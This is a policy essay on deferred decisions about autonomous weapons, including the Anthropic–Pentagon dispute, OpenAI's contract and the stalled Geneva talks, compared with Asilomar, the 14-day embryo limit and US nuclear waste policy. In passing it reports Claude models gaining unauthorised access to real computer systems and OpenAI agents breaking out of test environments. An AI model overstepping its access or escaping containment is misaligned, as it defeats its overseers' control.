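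The Pentagon is building an organisation around autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the military services have orders to create career fields in robotics. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Many of the command's drones will presumably have human pilots, but within a few years thousands of people may have careers that depend on the spread of autonomy.

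### Anthropic's two refusals

The directive covers the military, but a company can also decide what its AI may do in a weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different kind of reason for each. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

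Amodei called mass surveillance of Americans "incompatible with democratic values". A better model would not change that answer and might make the problem worse, because powerful AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons, by contrast, "may prove critical for our national defense", but he refused to support them because today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" and the guardrails they need "don't exist today".

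Anthropic's refusal on surveillance is therefore unconditional, while its refusal on autonomous weapons is a deferral that holds until the technology improves. Under scaling policies, a company promises more restraint as its models become more capable, but here each better model Anthropic builds weakens its reason for refusing.

However, capability and reliability don't always improve together. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A more capable model can also do more damage when it oversteps its limits, so the next release did not by itself resolve Amodei's objection.

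He did not describe a test that would end the refusal, and it would be hard to write one. Suppose Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed to allow a weapon that wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon met this standard, testers would need about 3,000 realistic, independent trials without a single such mistake, because a weapon that failed once in 1,000 engagements would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. They would have to repeat many of the trials when the software changed or the enemy found a new way to disguise its trucks. Anthropic and the Pentagon would also need to agree on what to compare the weapon with, since soldiers make mistakes too. A weapon that fails once in 500 engagements might still be safer than tired troops at night.

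Amodei's other condition, proper oversight, is even harder to test. He wrote that without it, these weapons can't be relied on to show the critical judgment of professional troops. Trials can measure how often a weapon hits the wrong target, but they can't determine how much oversight is proper.

It is also unclear who would apply a test. Anthropic understands the model, while the Pentagon knows the weapon, the battlefield and the classified results. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. They could perhaps have used the directive's two reviews, with Anthropic lifting its refusal for any weapon that passed both and whose test results it had seen. The Pentagon would have kept the final decision, and Anthropic would have had to trust officials' judgment of acceptable risk, but Anthropic would at least have known what conditions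 had to be met before it lifted its refusal.

### The Pentagon's answer and the courts

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose. In January it had adopted a policy requiring all its AI suppliers to allow this, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. Its officials argued that a private company should not set military policy, because elected leaders answer to voters and commanders answer to the law, while nobody can vote out the head of an AI company. They also worried that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation.

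Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic sells.

I find the Pentagon's argument about accountability stronger than its appeal to the law. "Lawful" would be a meaningful limit if a law addressed these weapons specifically. The laws of war do apply to them, but the detailed American rules are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore leaves most of the decision to the Pentagon.

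The dispute was also more about the future than the present. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could probably have accepted the refusal for a while with little military disadvantage. Instead, it threatened to drop Anthropic, to force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, and to label it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. Amodei observed that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and invoking the Act implied that it was essential.

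The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

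The judges ruled on retaliation and procurement powers, not on when a model would be reliable enough to aim a weapon. But the September ruling does affect whether a supplier can postpone that decision. A company that wants to allow a use now and reconsider later has to keep some control over its model, and the court accepted that such control can count against the company. In his June memorandum, Trump likewise told agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A supplier can still refuse before it signs, but changing its mind afterwards will be much harder, so a supplier with doubts has more reason to refuse at the start.

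### Google's pledge and OpenAI's contract

A flat refusal doesn't necessarily last longer than a "not yet". In 2018, after employees protested against work on a Pentagon drone project, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. The pledge had no expiry date and didn't depend on the state of the technology. Google removed it in February 2025, citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight", and the Pentagon's 2012 policy also used the word "appropriate".

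Google's change was easy to see because anyone could compare the old list with the new one. But if Anthropic someday decides that its models are reliable enough, it can start supplying autonomous weapons without retracting any of Amodei's statement.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Amodei's statement. The contract allows all lawful uses, but OpenAI announced that its models would not direct autonomous weapons. The wording it published is narrower, and rules out independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, not control over each attack, so the clause may rule out very little.

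Other terms probably restrict the Pentagon more. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems running, and would not install the models on weapons. A drone that has lost its data link can't use a model in a data centre. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not automatically loosen the contract.

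| Policy | What it rules out | What could end the limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No type of weapon, but most autonomous ones need approval | Approval or a waiver | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Google's pledge (2018) | AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people | Nothing stated; Google dropped it in 2025 | Google |
| Anthropic's refusal (2026) | Powering fully autonomous weapons | Reliable models and proper guardrails | Not stated |
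| OpenAI's contract (2026) | Directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | New terms, or rules that never required control | Mostly the Pentagon |

### The talks in Geneva

A company that refuses to build autonomous weapons can lose the work to a competitor, and a country that refuses to use them may face an enemy that does. An international agreement could in principle solve both problems. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, which in practice lets any country block a decision.

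In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. These confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability can't be transferred to a machine. They also allow the interaction between people and machines to "take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. That wording is acceptable both to governments that want a person to approve every strike and to those that think careful programming at the factory is enough.

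The 2023 mandate required a group of experts to work out the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and to report to a review conference in 2026. So for three years the experts could draft rules without settling whether the rules would bind anyone. By September 2026 they had adopted a report that, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the United States and Russia had helped to weaken. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account of the conference that followed is detailed enough to show how a deferral is drafted.

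The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week. Then the wording began to change:

- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
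- On Friday afternoon, the delegates had a "framework protocol" in front of them, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia objected to the last strong wording in the text, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames American opposition. According to Løvold, the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week, so Russia's final veto may have made an American one unnecessary.

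The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and are to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. This deferral has a date, unlike OpenAI's "at some point" in 2023. But the governments will only receive a recommendation in 2028, and any one of them can block it. If they then agree on another mandate, they will still have kept to the timetable.

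Consensus would be hard to reach even without determined opponents. The convention has about 128 parties. If each were 99 percent likely to accept a given text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. In practice, opposition is more predictable, because the countries with the most advanced programmes would lose the most from a ban and, like every other party, can veto it. Similarly, the side that was ahead in the missile talks of 1969 to 1972 had little interest in a freeze.

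Løvold concludes that governments that are serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the convention. Supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did this after the convention had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might follow the same path. It would give its members a common standard and put some pressure on other countries, but in its early years it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

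### What armies did in the meantime

During these talks, the default was to let work on autonomous weapons continue. In 2021 a UN panel reported that one side in Libya's civil war had, in 2020, used drones that could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had chosen any targets themselves or killed anyone in that mode.

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, but it mostly concerns partial autonomy. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres, so both Ukraine and Russia have fitted drones with software that keeps following a target after the pilot has picked it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about 20 drones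 to get 15 hits, down from 100. Commanders under attack are unlikely to give up that advantage while diplomats negotiate a definition.

Under the American directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. If a later version loses sight of its target and looks for another vehicle of the same type, it is autonomous, though the difference may be only a software update. In the United States, that update should lead to a new senior review, but engineers in a war may send it to the front within a week.

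A rule that a human must approve each strike could be satisfied by someone who exercises very little judgment. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that its analysts check targets independently.

The American and Chinese leaders discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the month of the Geneva conference. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America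 found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Even in writing, a requirement that humans be "involved" would allow almost any autonomous weapon, since a commander who switches one on is involved. The two presidents' spoken statements may make an agreement easier to propose later, but for now they don't require either army to do anything differently or give either country a way to check on the other.

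### Whether to leave the terms open

There are decent reasons for not setting the rules yet. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the disagreement over the term as a serious gap in policy. A definition could be so broad that it outlaws ship defences that have shot at incoming missiles for decades, or too narrow to cover whatever engineers build next.

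Autonomous weapons might also spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Nobody has shown this in a real war, but a permanent ban would make it hard to find out. The War on the Rocks essay adds that American forces might have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, and a weapon that needed a person's approval for each shot would then be useless.

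Opponents answer that armies will set the rule while diplomats wait. International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that states form standards of "appropriate" force partly by developing and using weapons, well before any treaty exists. Once many armies have relied for years on drones that complete attacks on their own, a negotiator who proposes banning them will sound unreasonable. The meaning of "appropriate" is especially easy to set this way because it depends entirely on what people have come to accept.

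I think the opponents are right about how the standard forms, but it doesn't follow that every autonomous weapon should be illegal. The missing definition is also a weaker excuse for waiting than it seems, because governments can restrict some uses before they agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the rest, it proposed limits on where and when armies may use them and against which targets.

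The Pentagon already makes a similar distinction. Its directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they fire at objects, so American officials have had to tell these weapons apart from ones that target people. They could use the same distinction to set an interim limit, such as a halt to weapons that target people without supervision, while the experts in Geneva debate the remaining questions. Such a limit would be easiest to adopt now, before any army depends on those weapons.

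## Three older cases: gene splicing, embryo research and nuclear waste

Biology offers a precedent for stopping the riskiest uses of a technology while experts argue about the rest. In 1974 geneticists paused two kinds of experiment until they could agree on how to do them safely. Since the 1980s, human embryo researchers have worked within a fixed limit of 14 days. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have kept running for decades while the government looked for a permanent place to put their waste.

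| Question | Gene splicing | Embryo research | Nuclear waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was open? | How to do certain experiments safely, if at all | Whether to study embryos older than 14 days | Where to put used reactor fuel for good |
| What went on meanwhile? | Two kinds of experiment stopped | Research continued up to the limit | Reactors kept running and getting licences |
| What reopened it? | A conference planned in advance | Laboratories came close to the limit in 2016 | Lawsuits and new licence applications |
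| Who decided? | The scientists, then their main funder | Parliament, advised by a regulator | A regulator that could not build a repository itself |
| What came of it? | Work resumed after seven months, under rules that later loosened | The limit stands, but the regulator wants 28 days | No repository |

### Gene splicing: stop first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Berg dropped that part of the experiment. Two years later a new method made such work much easier, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy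 of Sciences to look into the danger.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) was the reply from a committee chaired by Berg. On 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For other animal DNA, the committee asked scientists only to think carefully before going ahead.

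The condition for resuming was vague. The committee asked scientists to wait until someone had "better evaluated" the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. But it also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was the first voluntary one in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

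About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the debate from tapes and interviews. On the last morning the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people then opposed the organisers' full statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter that started the pause.

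The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched safeguards to four levels of estimated risk. Researchers wore lab coats and didn't eat at the bench at the lowest level, and worked behind air locks and showered on the way out at the highest. The participants were especially hopeful about weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

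The day after the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that they bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, including one for a total moratorium, but passed none.

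By 1978 the guidelines looked stricter than they needed to be, but the 1976 text had no procedure for changing them. The NIH added one that December. In January 1980 it relaxed the precautions for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Some scientists wanted to make all the rules voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

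The halt taught biologists little about the hazards because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they considered dangerous were the ones that would eventually have to provide the answers. But the seven months gave scientists time to agree on safeguards, which then let them learn at lower risk. In 1977, participants at a meeting concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous gut germ.

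### Why biologists kept to the halt

Few people had to agree. The leading laboratories formed one international community that read the same journals and met at the same conferences. Its members expected to see each other's results published, so a breach would have been hard to hide. The signatories also included Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method together. In the missile talks, by contrast, each side suspected the other of trying to preserve a lead or keep its rival from catching up.

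Most of the money for recombinant DNA research was public. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that the NIH could set laboratory standards partly because it was the main funder. The halt was voluntary, but a researcher who ignored it would presumably have put their next grant at risk. Once the guidelines existed, an agency could make its grantees comply without a new law.

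The request was also modest, covering two kinds of experiment for what turned out to be seven months and leaving biologists plenty of other work. Nobody yet had a product to sell. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, only in 1976. If Berg had called for a halt a few years later, he would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues. By 2008 he doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

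Fear of outside control also helped. The evening before the vote, a law professor told the scientists about negligence and liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had begun.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called the technology possibly the most potent one for biological warfare, then said the meeting wasn't designed to deal with that. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that one working group had written a statement urging a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left it out of their draft. Baltimore told the participants that they were too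 divided over whether such limits violated the right of free inquiry.

Some participants still wanted the conference to declare that nobody should ever do certain experiments. Berg offered a compromise that referred to the containment "available today", and the published statement says that some experiments should not go ahead "at this time", instead of ruling them out permanently.

The omission seemed defensible because governments were already dealing with weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, while states made the treaty. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add its own ban on work towards biological weapons because it considered the treaty broad enough.

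However, the Soviet Union, which joined the treaty, had begun a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons before Asilomar. A voluntary halt among civilian scientists could not have stopped it. The conference might at least have discussed how to detect such a programme, but a wider agenda could easily have prevented the organisers from reaching agreement, since they barely finished the narrow one before lunch on the last day.

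The organisers also set aside the ethics of altering human genes, and they gave the public little say. An activist group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation and for the halt to continue until the public was involved. None of its members attended, and the conference did not formally discuss the letter. Brenner later claimed that most people read it and threw it away. Asilomar quickly settled the question its organisers had chosen, but many people outside the conference had different questions. Opponents took their case to town meetings, courts and Congress, and by Fredrickson's account the quarrel lasted about five years.

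### Embryo research: continue up to a limit

After the first baby conceived outside the body was born in 1978, Britain had to decide what researchers could do with embryos in a laboratory. In 1984, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing embryos. According to *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, the committee weighed the benefits of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and the view that embryos deserve special protection. It chose a point before the appearance of the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form.

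Parliament made the limit law in 1990. Researchers must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator. Many other countries also adopted the 14-day limit.

Formally, Parliament banned research past the limit and did not promise to reconsider. In practice it had postponed the hard part of the question, because nobody could yet do the research it had banned. The limit reassured the public, and it hardly restricted scientists because they rarely kept an embryo alive for much more than a week.

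That changed in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both stopped in time to respect the limit. It worked even in New York, where no federal law applied and following the professional guidelines was voluntary.

Five years later, in May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines and removed growing embryos past 14 days from the list of things researchers should not do. It did not set a new limit. It called for public discussion in each country and suggested that a special review could consider individual projects where the public and the law supported longer studies.

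In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the limit from 14 to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters chose 28 days mainly because scientists know very little about the two weeks after day 14 but can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies.

The law has not changed yet. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, whereas previously they could not keep them alive that long. *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes the four-phase review the council is conducting to inform any reform.

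#### Orderly revision or a limit that gave way

One can read this history as an orderly revision. Laboratories stopped where they had agreed to stop. Eight years passed between the experiments and the regulator's recommendation, and the regulator can't change the law alone. It also gave reasons and heard objections. HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, and that others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before Parliament allows a longer period. The board decided that, on balance, the arguments favoured an extension.

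The less flattering reading is that the limit lasted while it blocked almost no research and lost its defenders once it began to block some. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls it remarkable that the rule has lasted well over three decades. But hardly anyone was able to break it for the first 26 years after Parliament adopted it, so its survival shows little about how firmly people would defend it. The stem-cell society softened its guidelines within five years of the first experiments that came close to the limit.

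The fairer reading depends partly on why Warnock's committee chose 14 days. If an embryo gains a moral claim to protection when the streak appears, scientists' new ability to reach that point is no reason to move the limit. If the number was a compromise between respect for embryos and the benefits of research, larger benefits are a good reason to reconsider it. The committee seems to have had both reasons in mind, so each side can claim to be faithful to it.

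Evidence about public opinion is also inconclusive. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against extending the 14-day limit, reports that 97 percent of public submissions opposed an extension, but people with strong views are the most likely to write in. A study described in BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* found that the people surveyed largely favoured further research.

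So far, the record fits orderly revision somewhat better, because the limit has held for the ten years since researchers first came near it. It may even discourage projects that would only approach day 14, as the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours a 28-day limit, complains. But Parliament never specified what evidence would justify a longer limit, so it is hard to tell whether the case for 28 days rests on new knowledge or on the wish to continue. The same argument could start again once someone can keep an embryo alive for 27 days.

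The law has also lagged behind what laboratories can make. In 2023 scientists in Israel used stem cells, without egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resembled a 14-day-old embryo. A limit that counts days from fertilisation doesn't obviously apply to these structures, because no fertilisation took place. The same kind of policy drift weakened the missile treaty.

### Nuclear waste: continue and promise a solution

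A reactor can use its fuel rods for four to six years. After that they no longer produce energy efficiently, but they emit enough radiation to kill someone standing next to them within minutes, and they stay dangerous for far longer than any government has lasted. Experts agree that spent rods belong in a permanent repository deep underground. The United States doesn't have one, so plants keep the rods in pools of water and later move some to large steel and concrete casks.

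The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, knew it was relying on a waste repository that did not exist. In 1977 it declared that it would stop licensing reactors if it lost "reasonable confidence" that someone would eventually dispose of the waste safely. Two years later a federal court told it to consider whether a solution would be available by the time two plants' licences expired. The NRC responded with a general finding, the Waste Confidence Decision, that it could rely on whenever it licensed a plant. The NRC's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010) recounts how that finding changed.

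| Year of decision | When a repository would open | Longest wait this implied | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a plant's licence ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | 25 years | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | 35 years | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | No limit | At least 60 years |

The NRC first estimated that the repository would be ready in 2007–2009, when the licences in the court case would expire. Six years later, the expected wait was a decade longer. In 2010 the NRC dropped the date, so outsiders could no longer show that the repository was late.

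In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress required the Department of Energy to start collecting used fuel from nuclear plants by 31 January 1998, in exchange for a fee from the plants' owners. The department had nowhere to put the fuel and missed the deadline. The owners sued, and taxpayers have since paid them more than $10 billion in damages, but the payments didn't produce a repository.

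The government came closest at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress approved the site in 2002 over the state's objections, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. In March 2010, under President Obama, the department asked to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board refused the request that June (Congressional Research Service, 2010), but the administration had already asked Congress for no further money for the project.

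#### What reopened the question

The NRC passed up several chances to reconsider its promise. In 1999 it said it would reconsider once work on the repository had ended, or if an unexpected event raised substantial doubt about its findings. In 2005, its *State of Nevada; Denial of a Petition for Rulemaking* rejected Nevada's request to amend the 2025 date. By December 2010 the NRC assumed that Yucca Mountain would not be built, but it still had not found that its conditions for a review had been met. It was reviewing the decision anyway, because it expected many applications for new reactors and wanted to process them efficiently.

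*Obama Administration*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the link between waste and new licences hardly mattered for about 30 years because no company wanted to build a plant. This may explain why the moving date caused so little trouble. But older plants also needed licence renewals, which relied on the same finding.

In June 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the 2010 decision. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) wrote in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". The court required the NRC to study what would happen if no repository ever opened, though not to predict when one would. It reasoned that "reasonable assurance" of success still leaves some chance of failure, and that an agency must consider how bad that failure would be.

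That August, in response to the ruling, the NRC suspended final decisions on new reactor licences and renewals that relied on the old finding, according to the National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions* (2012). The suspension lasted about two years and was close to the consequence stated in the 1977 policy. The NRC resumed licensing in 2014, after finishing a study that covered indefinite storage at the plants. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new analysis but noted that the country still had no permanent solution.

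The NRC had now considered the possibility that there would be no repository, which was an improvement on leaving it out. But it had also dropped the condition on which reactor licences were supposed to depend, a confident forecast that there would be a repository, and now required only an acceptable assessment of the consequences of not having one.

The last date the NRC gave, 2025, has passed. American plants hold roughly 90,000 tonnes of used fuel and add about 2,000 tonnes a year. In June 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a licence for a private storage site in Texas, but that site would be temporary too. Finland has built a deep repository, so the American failure is mainly political.

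#### Whether the delay did harm

Defenders of the American approach can say that nothing terrible has happened. The NRC told the court that leaks from storage pools had negligible near-term health effects and that pool fires were extremely unlikely. Casks have an excellent safety record. The fuel also remains accessible, so a future government can still bury it. If interim storage does little harm, going ahead may have been the right choice even without a reliable promise to revisit it, as in the earlier example with a small possible loss.

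The court accepted that an overall risk could be small, but it did not accept that future leaks would be harmless because past ones had been. The past leaks might have been harmless because of conditions at particular plants or "even sheer luck". A good record can prove little about future safety. If, for illustration, the chance of a seriously harmful leak somewhere in the country were 2 percent a year, there would be a 55 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one, and a 70 percent chance of at least one in the next 60.

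The NRC also relied on its own inspections, which the judges thought amounted to saying that leaks would not occur because the NRC was "on duty". Relying on inspections for a century requires every later government to keep paying the inspectors. So the reply about small harm is persuasive for the decades so far but much weaker for the centuries to come. It also weakens the promise itself, because the safer storage appears, the less reason anyone has to build the repository. In the same 2010 decision that removed the date, the NRC doubled its estimate of how long storage would be safe.

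### What the cases can tell us about AI

In each case, what was allowed during the wait strongly influenced what happened next. Biologists who wanted to resume their experiments had a strong reason to finish the rules quickly. Nuclear plant owners could keep operating without a repository, so they had much less to lose from delay, and Nevada residents had good reason to prefer it. An AI company that stops a training run until its safeguards are ready is in the biologists' position, while one that keeps training as it waits for governments to help is closer to the plant owners' position.

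The 1974 halt would be hard to copy in AI, even though only a handful of companies train the most capable models and few people would have to agree. Private investors pay for most of the work, no single funder can attach conditions to it, and a seven-month pause would now delay products worth billions of dollars. It may be more useful to copy the order in which the biologists acted, starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as evidence accumulated. AI companies' scaling policies usually add precautions as evidence of danger grows instead. OpenAI's call for safety documentation before large training runs continue is a step towards the biologists' approach.

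The 14-day limit is clearer than AI thresholds because it is a fixed number of days. Two laboratories on different continents knew when to stop without having to agree on what "significantly help" means. Scientists also took 26 years after the 1990 Act to come near the limit, whereas OpenAI's first Critical model arrived 16 months after the company rewrote its definition of that level. AI companies therefore have far less time to reconsider a threshold calmly before a model reaches it.

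The nuclear case is the closest match to the hope that a response will exist by the time it is needed. The NRC could predict that a repository would be available but could not build one, just as Anthropic could write security standards that it couldn't meet without help from governments. Both organisations eventually dropped the requirement they couldn't fulfil and promised a fuller analysis of the risks. The dangers differ, however. Used fuel stays in its pool or cask unless something goes wrong, and its radioactivity slowly declines. AI models become more capable with each generation, thieves can copy them, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of test environments.

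Three cases can't show how often each default works, especially when they differ in so many other ways. They are also unusually well documented, and each neatly illustrates a different default. Postponed decisions that people quietly forgot leave fewer records and attract fewer historians. Asilomar is famous largely because people consider it a success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to check whether that was true and what it might teach people about AI (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

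A more serious limitation is that the feared disasters did not happen. Gene splicing in laboratories proved much safer than the scientists at Asilomar had feared, and stored nuclear fuel has so far done little harm. The embryo dispute was mostly about ethics rather than the risk of a deadly accident. We can therefore learn little about the revisit probability from these three cases. Biologists showed that they could stop for seven months and then loosen their rules when the risks looked smaller than feared. They never had to find out whether they could have stopped again if serious dangers had emerged once Genentech was selling its first drugs.

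## Rules that make a postponed decision come due

A deadline puts pressure on people only if they would dislike what happens when they miss it. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 had a conference to prepare for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a date for its repository, but it could move the date and keep licensing reactors. Legislators have tried several ways to make missing a deadline unpleasant, with very uneven results.

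### Expiry dates

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen studied laws that end on a set date unless the legislature renews them. With these laws, supporters must assemble a majority to keep the law, rather than opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. Gersen thought temporary laws were especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators can act on limited evidence and decide again when they know more.

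The Patriot Act shows how an expiry date can force a later decision. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the American government new surveillance powers and set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, one of the two it left temporary, was the government's legal basis for collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, a program Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The whole provision was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress passed a law that renewed it but ended the bulk collection. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

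The expiry date gave critics of Section 215 a chance to seek changes, which critics of the fourteen permanent provisions no longer had. But Congress had renewed the section several times with little change, and the 2015 deadline led to reform only because of a leak.

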